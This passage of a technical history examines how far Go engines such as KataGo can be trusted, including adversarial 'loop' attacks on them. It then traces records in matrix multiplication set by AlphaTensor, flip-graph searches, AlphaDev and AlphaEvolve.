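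More search did not reliably help, so an engine's verdict is not necessarily better because it searched longer. As the researchers raised the limit from 100 visits to 102,400, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one puzzle, KataGo found a winning move after about 1,600 visits and later switched to a losing one. In another, where only one move wins, almost all the search went to a losing move after 25,600 visits.

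KataGo was also better at finding a good move than at finding the best one. In 345 positions where some move improved the board at least as much as any alternative, KataGo always found a winning move but found one of these best moves only 74% of the time. If this carries over to earlier stages of the game, KataGo's rating of move 37 as sound is more reliable than its ranking of the move against three or four other sound moves.

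The puzzles are a harsh test because the smallest possible mistake loses the game. They also differ greatly from the position at move 37, because most of the board in each puzzle is already settled. At move 37 the board had 325 empty points, too many for any exact solver to handle.

### Opponents trained to beat it

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, exposed much larger errors. They trained an attacking program solely to beat KataGo, by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo and learning only from the attacker's moves. The attacker plays Go badly by ordinary standards. It lets KataGo build a huge lead while luring it into connecting its stones in a closed loop, then surrounds the loop and captures it.

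KataGo misjudges whether such loops are safe. In one game that the team describes in *Game analysis*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 91% on move 248 and below 1% on its next turn. The estimate was back above 99% at move 254, fell below 1% at move 266, and rose to 99% two moves later. The attacker captured the loop at move 273. Until move 189 of another game, KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found.

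The attack could beat KataGo even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. In some positions, KataGo missed the right move even when the researchers let it examine a billion. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat several top programs without a computer's help. Some other programs therefore share the fault, so checking with another engine would not necessarily reveal it.

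KataGo's developers responded by adding looped positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and a more thorough one, which trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The defended programs did well against the attacks they had trained on, but new attackers could still beat them.

| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
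|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original loop attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on looped positions | Retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, trained on more such positions | Another retrained loop attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained loop attack | 512 | 81% |

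Training the new attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and loop attacks beat that too. They suspect the weakness comes from self-play, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never learn about positions that neither side would create.

Morse says the obvious versions of the trick no longer work on KataGo, though he believes many less obvious weaknesses remain. He still estimates KataGo is within about 14 points of perfect play, partly because the best programs can barely beat one another. Programs with the same blind spot would also play each other closely, which weakens this argument.

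People can still find mistakes in KataGo's ordinary play too. In 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, an advantage worth about 18 points. He won the last game by 11.5 points, so he lost only about seven points of that advantage over the whole game. KataGo was playing without some of its special settings for handicap games, and Morse does not believe Shin could keep an even game close. But Morse thought Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games and was weaker at judging which of several resulting positions was best.

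Wu describes the same division of strengths. KataGo is weakest when a long, sharp sequence must be calculated precisely, and far better than people at choosing between quiet moves with different long-term merits. Move 37 was a quiet move, and the board had no looped chain for KataGo to misread, so KataGo's known failures do little to undermine its evaluation that the move was sound.

### Conditions that hold without exception

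If KataGo recommends a shoulder hit on the fifth line, it goes against the usual advice, but that advice has exceptions, so this doesn't prove the recommendation is an error. Fluri and colleagues therefore tested a chess engine only with statements that have no exceptions. Each test has the form "if these positions are related in a certain way, then their true values must be too".

Besides rotating and mirroring boards, they compared Leela Chess Zero's ratings before and after a forced move. A player with only one legal move has no decision to make, so the chance of winning should stay the same. They also checked whether the rating changed after the move the engine recommended. Ratings ran from −1 to 1, and the engine examined 400 positions each time.

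| Test | Positions | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board rotated or mirrored | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Forced move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| The two sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Gross errors were rare, although a search designed to find them turned up as many as nine times more than random sampling. Small errors were common in some tests. In almost a fifth of positions from real games, a recommended move changed the rating by more than 0.05, which is 2.5 percentage points in the chance of winning, leaving draws aside. Chess results don't transfer directly to Go, but they are a reason to be wary when an engine separates two good moves by a percentage point or two. Any claim that move 37 was the single best move would depend on that kind of margin.

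The same test would work on move 37. A Go board has eight equivalent orientations, including reflections, and Go has no pawns or castling to make direction matter. Anyone with KataGo could enter the position after move 36 in all eight orientations and compare the ratings. If they differed widely, at least some would have to be wrong, but similar ratings could still all be wrong.

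## October 2022: AlphaTensor multiplies matrices in fewer steps

The verdict on move 37 depends on how far one trusts KataGo, but anyone can check a matrix multiplication algorithm exactly. In October 2022, DeepMind's *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog et al., 2022) described AlphaTensor, a program that searches for ways to multiply matrices using fewer multiplications. It builds on AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing itself. Aja Huang, who had placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul, was one of AlphaTensor's main developers.

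### Strassen's seven products

The usual method of multiplying two matrices finds each entry in the product by taking a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, multiplying their numbers in pairs and adding up the results. For two *n*×*n* matrices, each of the *n*² entries takes *n* multiplications, so the total is *n*³, or 8 for 2×2 matrices and 64 for 4×4 matrices. Matrix multiplication takes up much of the computing time in weather models, computer graphics and neural networks.

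Bläser (2013) writes in *Fast Matrix Multiplication* that the standard method looks so natural it is hard to imagine a better one. According to the introduction to a reprint of Strassen's *Gaussian Elimination is Not Optimal* (1969), Strassen may have been trying to prove that no method could use fewer than *n*³ multiplications when he found one that did.

Let the first matrix have *a* and *b* in its top row and *c* and *d* in its bottom row, and let the second have *e* and *f* above *g* and *h*. Strassen's method computes seven products:

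| Product | Formula |
|---|---|
| *p*₁ | (*a* + *d*)(*e* + *h*) |
| *p*₂ | (*c* + *d*)*e* |
| *p*₃ | *a*(*f* − *h*) |
| *p*₄ | *d*(*g* − *e*) |
| *p*₅ | (*a* + *b*)*h* |
| *p*₆ | (*c* − *a*)(*e* + *f*) |
| *p*₇ | (*b* − *d*)(*g* + *h*) |

Adding and subtracting these products gives all four entries of the answer:

| Entry | Usual method | Strassen's method |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | *ae* + *bg* | *p*₁ + *p*₄ − *p*₅ + *p*₇ |
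| Top right | *af* + *bh* | *p*₃ + *p*₅ |
| Bottom left | *ce* + *dg* | *p*₂ + *p*₄ |
| Bottom right | *cf* + *dh* | *p*₁ + *p*₃ − *p*₂ + *p*₆ |

The top right entry is the quickest to check by hand:

*p*₃ + *p*₅ = *a*(*f* − *h*) + (*a* + *b*)*h* = *af* − *ah* + *ah* + *bh* = *af* + *bh*

The unwanted product *ah* appears once with each sign and cancels.

For single numbers, this takes more work overall, because it saves one multiplication but uses 18 additions and subtractions instead of 4, and modern chips multiply about as fast as they add. The method helps when the letters stand for blocks, which are smaller matrices inside a large one. Adding two blocks takes far less work than multiplying them, so with large enough blocks, saving one multiplication outweighs 14 extra additions. For two 16×16 matrices cut into 8×8 blocks, Strassen's method takes 7,872 operations, including additions,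 compared with 7,936 for the standard method.

The method works on blocks because it never swaps the order of a multiplication. For matrices, unlike numbers, *xy* and *yx* usually differ. In the check above, the letters from the first matrix stay to the left of those from the second, so the terms still cancel.

### From 49 multiplications to an exponent

A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks. Strassen's method multiplies two such 4×4 matrices with seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications, for a total of 49.

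A scheme that multiplies *n*×*n* matrices with *R* multiplications can be applied recursively to larger matrices. With *k* levels of recursion, it multiplies matrices of size *N* = *n*^*k* with *R*^*k* multiplications. This equals *N* raised to the power log_*n*(*R*), so the count for a small scheme determines how fast the work grows. The exponent is 3 for the usual method, log₄(49) ≈ 2.81 for Strassen's and log₄(47) ≈ 2.78 for a 4×4 scheme with 47 multiplications.

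Lowering the exponent from 2.81 to 2.78 saves a larger share of the work as matrices grow. Multiplying two matrices of size 4,096, which is 4⁶, takes 68.7 billion multiplications by the usual method, 13.8 billion with the 49-multiplication scheme and 10.8 billion with a 47-multiplication one. In 2022, theorists already had methods with an exponent of about 2.37, but those are faster only for astronomically large matrices.

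The record of 49 covered only schemes that work on blocks. *A brief history of matrix product* (2012) describes an earlier trick by Shmuel Winograd that roughly halves the number of multiplications but relies on *xy* = *yx*. For 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers, it takes 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method applied twice. But it fails on blocks, so it can't be applied at several levels.

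### A scheme as a sum of simple arrays

Before AlphaTensor, researchers had turned the search for such schemes into a puzzle about a tensor, in this case a three-dimensional array of numbers. For 2×2 matrices the array has 4×4×4 = 64 cells, of which eight contain 1 and the rest contain 0. Each cell corresponds to one entry of the first matrix, one of the second and one of the answer. It contains 1 if the usual formula for that entry of the answer includes the product of the other two. For example, the top left entry of the answer is *ae* + *bg*, so the cell (*a*, *e*, top left) contains 1 and the cell (*a*, *h*, top left) contains 0.

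Each multiplication in a scheme also has an array, built from three lists of numbers. List *u* specifies how much of each entry of the first matrix goes into the multiplication, and list *v* does the same for the second matrix. List *w* specifies how much of the result to add to each entry of the answer. Each cell of the array holds the product of the matching numbers from the three lists.

Strassen's method adds the product *p*₃ = *a*(*f* − *h*) to both right-hand entries of the answer. The array for *p*₃ therefore has 1 at (*a*, *f*, top right) and (*a*, *f*, bottom right), and −1 at (*a*, *h*, top right) and (*a*, *h*, bottom right). Only the 1 at (*a*, *f*, top right) belongs in the target, so the arrays for the other products have to cancel the rest. For example, the array for *p*₅ has 1 at (*a*, *h*, top right), which cancels the −1 there.

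A scheme is correct exactly when its arrays add up to the target. The usual method uses eight arrays with a single 1 in each, and Strassen's uses seven that overlap and partly cancel. A scheme with fewer multiplications has to reach the same sum with fewer arrays. For 4×4 matrices, the target has 16×16×16 = 4,096 cells, 64 of which contain 1. Finding the smallest number of arrays is NP-hard, which means that nobody has an efficient general method for it.

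### How AlphaTensor plays the game

DeepMind turned the puzzle into a single-player game. The game's state is an array that starts as the target. On each move, the player chooses lists *u*, *v* and *w*, and the game subtracts their array from the state. When only zeros remain, the subtracted arrays add up to the target, so the moves form a correct scheme with one multiplication per move.

The player loses one point for each move, so the shortest successful game scores highest. If the player runs out of moves, usually after 125, it also loses points based on an upper estimate of how many more moves the remaining array would need.

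For ordinary arithmetic, DeepMind allowed only the whole numbers from −2 to 2 in the lists. Each move for 4×4 matrices consists of 48 such numbers, so there are 5⁴⁸, or about 4 × 10³³, possible moves, compared with around 250 in Go. In arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, there are still about 280 trillion possible moves.

A neural network takes the remaining array and the most recent moves as input. It can't rate trillions of moves one by one, so it generates a sample of 32 candidates. It also estimates the future score, which is in effect the number of moves left in the game. It predicts a range of outcomes, and the search uses the average of the best quarter. This optimistic estimate makes sense because the game has no opponent and no luck, and DeepMind needed only the best game that AlphaTensor could find.

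The search runs up to 800 simulations per move and chooses between candidates with almost the same formula as AlphaGo, using each move's share of the sample as its prior. A low prior in AlphaGo only delayed the search from trying a move, whereas AlphaTensor's search can't consider a move that is missing from the sample at that point. The program may still find the missed move later in the game, because it can subtract arrays in any order.

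Few good schemes existed for the network to learn from, but it is easy to make a puzzle by starting from its answer. DeepMind generated random lists, added up their arrays to make a puzzle and kept the lists as the answer. It made 5 million puzzles this way and trained the network on them alongside AlphaTensor's own games. The random puzzles differ from matrix multiplication, but the mixture worked much better than either kind of training alone.

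DeepMind also rewrote the target in about 100,000 other bases, or coordinate systems. A change of basis produces a different array that needs the same number of terms, and a solution can be translated back into the original basis. AlphaTensor therefore had many versions of each puzzle to try and needed to solve only one. Some of the translated solutions contained −3 or −4, which AlphaTensor could not have output directly.

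To see how much each part mattered, the team repeated the search for 4×4 matrices in ordinary arithmetic with one part missing.

| Part removed | Multiplications in the best scheme |
|---|---|
| None | 49 |
| Random reordering and sign changes of the network's input | 53 |
| Changes of basis | 58 |
| Training on its own games | 60 |
| Synthetic puzzles | 64 |

Without the synthetic puzzles, AlphaTensor did no better than the usual method, and all the reduced versions in the table did worse than Strassen's 1969 method.

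Training on other matrix sizes also helped AlphaTensor. In arithmetic modulo 2, a version trained on every size up to 5×5 found the 47-multiplication scheme, but one trained only on 4×4 matrices stopped at 49. The team then gave a new version the solutions for multiplying 3×3 by 3×4 matrices and 3×4 by 4×4 matrices. It quickly found 47 again, which it did not do when given only one of the two sets.

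### The results

| Matrices | Arithmetic | Previous record | AlphaTensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 by 4×4 | Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | Ordinary | 49 | 49 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | Modulo 2 | 98 | 96 |
| 4×5 by 5×5 | Ordinary | 80 | 76 |

The usual method takes 100 multiplications for the last of these. The team also combined AlphaTensor's schemes to improve the records for more than 70 larger matrix sizes, with up to 12 rows or columns.

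Of the new records in the table, only the 47-multiplication scheme gives a better exponent than Strassen's method. A scheme for 5×5 matrices would need 91 multiplications or fewer to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*. The 76-multiplication scheme can be applied in three orientations to multiply 100×100 matrices with 76³ multiplications, which gives an exponent of about 2.82, slightly worse than Strassen's. It still uses the fewest multiplications of the listed schemes for a single product of the matrix sizes it was designed for.

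AlphaTensor also found many ways to match the old record. In ordinary arithmetic, the only previously known 4×4 scheme with 49 multiplications was Strassen's method applied twice. Fawzi and colleagues proved that at least 14,235 of AlphaTensor's schemes differ from it and from one another by more than a change of coordinates or a reordering. They did this by calculating quantities that such changes don't affect, so schemes with different quantities must differ in some other way. By contrast, all schemes that multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications are versions of Strassen's.

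### Why anyone could check the answer

Checking a scheme means expanding its products and comparing the result with the target. Ikenmeyer and Lysikov observe in *Strassen's 2×2 matrix multiplication algorithm* (2017) that existing proofs of Strassen's method all involved such explicit calculations.

Modulo 2, the check only requires counting. Each cell of the 47 arrays holds a 0 or a 1. In each of the 64 cells where the target has a 1, an odd number of the arrays must have a 1. In each of the other 4,032 cells, the number must be even. This takes fewer than 200,000 lookups, which is trivial for a computer. Because the calculation treats the matrix entries as symbols, it proves that the scheme works for every pair of matrices, while multiplying a few examples would test only those cases.

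DeepMind put the schemes online, so anyone could check them without trusting the program that found them. Reproducing the search was harder, which *OpenTensor* (Sun and Li, 2024) attributes to AlphaTensor's many tricks and the lack of source code. That difficulty matters to people who want to build on the method, but it doesn't affect whether the schemes are correct.

### What the 47 overturned

Forty-nine multiplications was only the best known result, but after 53 years some specialists took it for the limit. Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer, mathematicians in Linz who were running their own computer search for multiplication schemes, had skipped 4×4 matrices because they believed nobody could beat Strassen's method applied twice. After AlphaTensor's result, they tried the 4×4 case and found a different 47-multiplication scheme in a week of computing.

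The 47-multiplication scheme works only modulo 2, where addition and subtraction are the same, so terms can cancel that would not in ordinary arithmetic. Any scheme with whole-number coefficients that works in ordinary arithmetic also works modulo 2, but the reverse is not always true.

DeepMind tried to convert its 47-multiplication schemes from arithmetic modulo 2 to ordinary arithmetic by choosing a plus or minus sign for each 1. A program for logic problems proved that no choice of signs works for any of them. Some other scheme might still multiply ordinary 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications. The later 48-multiplication scheme for ordinary numbers, at least in the version in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026), does not work modulo 2 because it requires dividing by 2, which is zero in that arithmetic.

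Much of the press missed this restriction, as the Computational Complexity blog post *Alpha Tensor* (2022) pointed out two weeks after the announcement. DeepMind's announcement, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (2022), specified that the improvement on Strassen was "in a finite field", but a general reader could easily take those words for a technicality. The improvement from 80 to 76 holds for ordinary numbers but received less attention.

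### Why nobody can get below seven

For 2×2 matrices, however, mathematicians have proved that seven multiplications are necessary. In *The border rank of the multiplication of 2×2 matrices is seven*, Landsberg credits the proof to John Hopcroft and Leslie Kerr and, independently, to Winograd.

Wang (2026), in *Automated Lower Bounds for Bilinear Complexity over Finite Fields*, gives a short version of the proof for arithmetic modulo 2. In any correct scheme, the left-hand factor of each product is a sum of entries of the first matrix, such as *a* + *d*. If the first matrix is restricted to those for which one chosen sum is zero, that product is always zero, so the remaining products must be enough to handle all these matrices. Wang shows by cases that this restricted problem still needs at least six products, whichever sum is chosen, so the full problem needs at least seven.

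If AlphaTensor had reported a scheme for multiplying 2×2 matrices with six multiplications, a reader could have rejected it without checking the algebra, because no such scheme exists. Landsberg also proved that, over the complex numbers, six-multiplication schemes cannot approximate the right answer arbitrarily closely.

No one had proved the belief that multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes at least 49 multiplications. A general formula by Bläser, which Wang quotes, shows only that it takes at least 34, so anything from 34 to 48 was still possible, including AlphaTensor's 47.

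For 3×3 matrices, the record is 23 multiplications. Julian Laderman set it in 1976, and AlphaTensor matched it. In 2022 nobody knew whether 22 were enough. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (Tomar, October 2026) proved that they aren't, either modulo 2 or with whole-number coefficients. AI tools helped to find and write the proof. For schemes that use fractions, the minimum is still known only to be between 19 and 23.

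A computer can check Laderman's 23-multiplication scheme almost instantly, but proving that no better scheme exists can take vastly more work. Tomar had to rule out more than 75 million possible starting points for a 22-multiplication scheme. Building the stricter of two versions of the argument for the proof checker Lean took about 530,000 processor-hours, or 60 years on a single processor.

### Measured speed on two chips

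In a separate search for speed, DeepMind gave AlphaTensor an extra reward based on how quickly each correct scheme ran on a particular chip, using matrices of size 8,192 cut into 4×4 blocks. The resulting schemes use 49 multiplications, the same number as Strassen's method applied twice. DeepMind did not use the 47-multiplication scheme because these calculations use ordinary arithmetic.

The table gives the speedups over the standard method at that size. The figure for AlphaTensor on the Nvidia chip comes from *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, an article about the paper.

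| Chip | Strassen's method applied twice | AlphaTensor's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | about 4.2% | 8.5% |
| Google TPU v2 | 6.6% | 10.3% |

A method published in 1969 therefore already gave about half of the gain on the Nvidia chip and nearly two-thirds of the gain on Google's. DeepMind announced a speed-up of 10–20%. Gains on Google's chip grew with size, reaching 15.8% for matrices of size 20,480 with a scheme tuned for size 16,384.

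AlphaTensor's schemes use more additions than Strassen's method applied twice, yet they run faster because the compiler can merge many of the steps. Judging by the number of operations alone, a person would have expected them to be slower. The advantage also depends on the hardware, and a scheme tuned for one of the chips did less well on the other.

Timing an algorithm is a less certain check than expanding its products. When the team timed a single scheme repeatedly, its estimated lead over Strassen's method ranged from 4% to 11.6%, mainly because the Nvidia chip changes its own clock speed. For the published figures, they fixed the clock on that chip and took the median of 200 runs. They left out the time spent cutting the matrices into blocks and reassembling the answer, arguing that a carefully written program could make it negligible.

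Accuracy matters in practice as well as speed, because computers round ordinary numbers and the errors can build up. Brent shows in *Algorithms for Matrix Multiplication* that Strassen's method has a weaker guarantee against this than the usual method. One factor in the bound on the error, where lower is better, is 144 for Strassen's method applied twice and ranges from 136 to 1,046 for AlphaTensor's 49-multiplication schemes, which were found without any reward for accuracy.

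## 2022 to 2026: Further records, and disputes over what was new or useful

DeepMind's AlphaTensor cut the record for multiplying 5×5 matrices modulo 2 from 98 multiplications to 96. Days later, Kauers and Moosbauer (2022) published a scheme with 95 in *The FBHHRBNRSSSHK-Algorithm for Multiplication in ℤ₂⁵ˣ⁵ is still not the end of the story*. The letters in the title are the initials of AlphaTensor's 13 authors.

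### Random walks through correct schemes

AlphaTensor builds a scheme from scratch in each game, whereas Kauers and Moosbauer start from a scheme that already works and change it in small steps that keep it correct. They explained the method two months later in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication* (2022).

The basic step, a flip, needs two products with a factor in common. In the usual method for 2×2 matrices, *ae* goes into the top left entry of the answer and *af* into the top right. A flip replaces *ae* with *a*(*e* + *f*). The top left entry then contains an unwanted *af*, but the scheme already computes *af* and can subtract it there. The new scheme still gives the correct answer and still uses eight products.

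After enough flips, a scheme may contain three products such as *ae*, *af* and *a*(*e* + *f*). The third is the sum of the first two, so the scheme can drop it. The program makes random flips until a reduction like this is possible, then continues from the smaller scheme. For 2×2 matrices modulo 2, eight steps lead from the usual method to Strassen's, if schemes that differ only by a symmetry count as one.

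The program has no neural network and does not learn. It can take 100 million steps within minutes and needs almost no memory. For 3×3 matrices, more than 95% of the walks limited to 10 million steps reduced the number of multiplications from 27 to Laderman's 23. None reached 22, and Tomar has since proved that reaching 22 is impossible modulo 2.

For 5×5 matrices, Kauers and Moosbauer's searches got no lower than 97 multiplications when they started from the usual method, but reached 95 within seconds when they started from AlphaTensor's scheme with 96. Their 5×5 improvement therefore depended on AlphaTensor's result, but the program found their 4×4 scheme with 47 multiplications by starting from the usual method, which takes 64. It eventually found more than 100,000 4×4 schemes with 47 multiplications.

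If a simple random search can reach 47, the old record of 49 had probably lasted because few people had seriously tried to break it. Kauers and Moosbauer had thought breaking the record not worth trying. One reader of the blog post *Alpha Tensor* objected to its calling the step from 98 to 96 a breakthrough and the step from 96 to 95 a small improvement, arguing that each reduction is harder than the last. The post's author replied by asking whether Kauers and Moosbauer would have attempted their work if AlphaTensor had not shown that such improvements were possible. It seems they would not have attempted the 4×4 case.

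Kauers and Moosbauer also tested whether their schemes could work outside arithmetic modulo 2. A scheme with whole-number coefficients that is correct in ordinary arithmetic is also correct modulo 4, so they tried to extend each scheme from modulo 2 to modulo 4. They failed for every 4×4 scheme with 47 multiplications and for more than 30,000 5×5 schemes with 95 multiplications. For these schemes, the test rules out more than DeepMind's search for plus and minus signs did, because it covers whole-number coefficients of any size.

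They did set two records in ordinary arithmetic, cutting the number of multiplications from 98 to 97 for 5×5 matrices and from AlphaTensor's 63 to 62 for a 4×4 by a 4×5 matrix. *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over F2* (2026) traces a series of later records to the same method. Moosbauer and Poole (2025) made the largest step in *Flip Graphs with Symmetry and New Matrix Multiplication Schemes*, where they searched only among symmetric schemes and reached 93 multiplications for 5×5 matrices and 153 for 6×6. A 5×5 scheme with 91 multiplications or a 6×6 scheme with 152 would give a better exponent than Strassen's.

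### AlphaDev and the missing instruction

In June 2023, DeepMind announced AlphaDev, a program that looks for faster versions of basic routines such as sorting. It builds a routine one processor instruction at a time and learns by trial and error, as Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*. The routines it worked on sort only a few items, but programs that sort long lists call them repeatedly.

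AlphaDev's best-known discovery is a shorter routine for sorting three items, *A*, *B* and *C*. At one stage, the routine already has *B* no larger than *C* and must put the smallest of the three first. The standard code computed the minimum of all three. AlphaDev's code computes the minimum of *A* and *B* only, which saves an instruction that copies a value.

On its own, this step would be a mistake. If *A* = 3, *B* = 4 and *C* = 2, the smaller of *A* and *B* is 3, but the smallest item is 2. The earlier step ensures that *C* is never smaller than *B*, so this case can't occur. Google DeepMind (2023) compared the discovery to move 37, describing it as a shortcut that looks like a mistake.

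The comparison with move 37 holds for how the two looked to experts, but a sorting routine is much easier to check. A routine that only compares and moves items behaves the same way for any numbers in the same order. Three items have 13 possible orders, counting ties, and five have 541. A computer can test them all, whereas nobody can try every continuation of a game of Go. During the search, AlphaDev compared each routine's output with the correct result.

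AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five items are now part of the standard C++ library of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools. According to DeepMind figures quoted in a forum post by ericjmorey, sorting is up to 70% faster for short sequences and about 1.7% faster for sequences of more than 250,000 items. The small gain for long sequences matters mainly because, as Mankowitz and colleagues note, computers run such basic routines trillions of times a day.

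One line of reasoning justifies the shortcut, but that line is easy to see only once somebody has pointed to the instruction, so the shortcut was not necessarily easy to find. Engineers had been refining these routines for decades, according to DeepMind, and the instruction was still there. As with the 49 multiplications, it may have survived more because of where people had looked than because it was hard to remove.

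### AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps a collection of programs, uses language models to change them, scores the results automatically and builds the next round from the best ones. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), which uses a similar system, describes this process. AlphaEvolve does not train a network on the problem at hand.

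For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that searched for multiplication schemes. DeepMind reported improvements for 14 matrix sizes. The most famous scheme multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Unlike AlphaTensor's 47-multiplication scheme, it works on matrices of ordinary numbers as well as complex ones.

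Its coefficients are simple combinations of halves and *i*, so anyone can check it exactly, as with AlphaTensor's schemes.

Applied recursively, the scheme has an exponent of about 2.792, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's algorithm. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, it needs 12.2 billion multiplications instead of 13.8 billion. But these are multiplications of complex numbers, each of which takes at least three multiplications of real numbers. For matrices of real numbers, this extra work would outweigh the saving at any practical size.

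### Whether 48 was new

Winograd's trick had needed only 48 multiplications for 4×4 matrices decades earlier, but it fails on blocks. Working through it shows why. One entry of the answer comes from a row *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄ of the first matrix and a column *y*₁, *y*₂, *y*₃, *y*₄ of the second. The usual method needs four products for it. Winograd's method handles the first two terms with a single product:

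(*x*₁ + *y*₂)(*x*₂ + *y*₁) = *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*y*₁ + *y*₂*x*₂ + *y*₂*y*₁

Only the two middle terms belong in the answer. The first term depends only on the row and the last only on the column, so the method computes each once and subtracts it wherever it appears. Each of the 16 entries takes two products, for a total of 32. The corrections take two products for each of the four rows and four columns, which adds 16 and brings the total to 48.

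The problem is the term *y*₂*x*₂, which should be *x*₂*y*₂. For blocks, the two usually differ. AlphaEvolve's scheme never swaps a product like this, so it gives a better exponent. For entries that commute, meaning that *xy* = *yx*, *Exploring Commutative Matrix Multiplication Schemes via Flip Graphs* (Wood, 2025) lists a count of 46, which is lower than 48.

DeepMind noted in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed but could not be applied recursively to larger matrices. A reader who knows only that 48 is a new record could easily miss this distinction. The new scheme was the first 48-multiplication method that works on blocks. Recalculating it could not have shown that it was first, because that required knowing the older methods and working out what each one assumes.

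A contributor to the forum thread *New 4x4 algorithm found* raised a different objection, to DeepMind's phrase "48 scalar multiplications". The scheme also multiplies by constants such as ½. Those multiplications add little computation when the entries are large blocks, but they count like any others when the entries are single numbers. The contributor suggested doubling every coefficient to remove the halves. The result is then eight times too large, and each of its 16 entries must be multiplied by ⅛. Those 16 multiplications bring the total to 64, as many as the usual method, with far more additions. The contributor accepted the result for blocks and objected only to the wording.

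### The record in December 2026

In June 2025, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic showed that the complex numbers were unnecessary by producing a version that uses only fractions, also with 48 multiplications. Université de Lille's *Description of fast matrix multiplication algorithm*, an entry in a catalogue of such schemes, presents this version and gives 48 as the best known rank. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) examines more generally which complex schemes can be converted.

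Nobody has found a scheme with 47 multiplications outside arithmetic modulo 2. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection still marks the problem as unsolved, although in August 2026 it recorded AI and human solutions to other problems. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* describes a construction with an "inner dimension" of 47, but it still performs 48 multiplications.

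The flips that quickly led from 96 to 95 are impossible in the known family of 48-multiplication schemes. A flip needs two products with a common factor, and *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition* (2026) checks all 3,384 places where one could occur and finds none. Any other scheme with 48 multiplications must differ from a given member of the family in at least four products, apart from trivial changes such as reordering or rescaling, so a search that changes two products at a time cannot start there. A scheme with 47 multiplications could still exist elsewhere.

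Failed searches are weak evidence that no scheme with 47 multiplications exists. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* reports 400 training runs that looked for one, all unsuccessful. But the average remaining error fell just as smoothly at 48 and 49 multiplications, where schemes are known to exist, so the method doesn't indicate whether a scheme of a given length exists. Bläser's proven lower bound is 34, well below 47.

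Epoch AI rates the problem only "moderately interesting" and warns that someone might solve it with more computing power and no new mathematical insight. In that case, a result of 47 would be correct and new, but specialists would learn little from it.

AI has had a much larger effect on what is known about multiplying very large matrices. Specialists had long conjectured that the best possible exponent is 2, which would make multiplying two matrices almost as quick as writing them down. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's models found a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, which Shpilka (2026) explains in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On November 24, OpenAI published a manuscript in which it claims to prove that no method can do better. If the proof holds, the exponent is exactly 9/4 and the conjecture is false. Maier (2026) reports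 in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that the proof is 111 pages long and that a computer has checked only part of it.

Even if it holds, the new bound does not settle the 4×4 case. *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that multiplying *n*×*n* matrices would require at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For *n* = 4 that means at least 12, well below the known lower bound of 34. The report adds that the result will not make existing graphics chips faster.

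### Fewer multiplications, more of everything else

Rank counts multiplications but not additions, and the record schemes need many additions. The blog post *Matrix multiplication update* counts the multiplications and additions needed to multiply two 4×4 matrices modulo 2. A reader contributed the figures for the two 47-multiplication schemes, calculated from the published formulas.

| Method | Multiplications | Additions | Total |
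|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 64 | 48 | 112 |
| Winograd's (entries must commute) | 48 | 120 | 168 |
| Strassen's, applied twice | 49 | 165 | 214 |
| AlphaTensor's | 47 | 340 | 387 |
| Kauers and Moosbauer's | 47 | 414 | 461 |

Modulo 2, an addition and a multiplication each take a single logic gate, so for one small product the usual method needs the fewest gates and the two record schemes need the most. Reusing partial sums could probably reduce the counts for the record schemes. Strassen's method originally needed 18 additions at each level, and others later cut this to 15.

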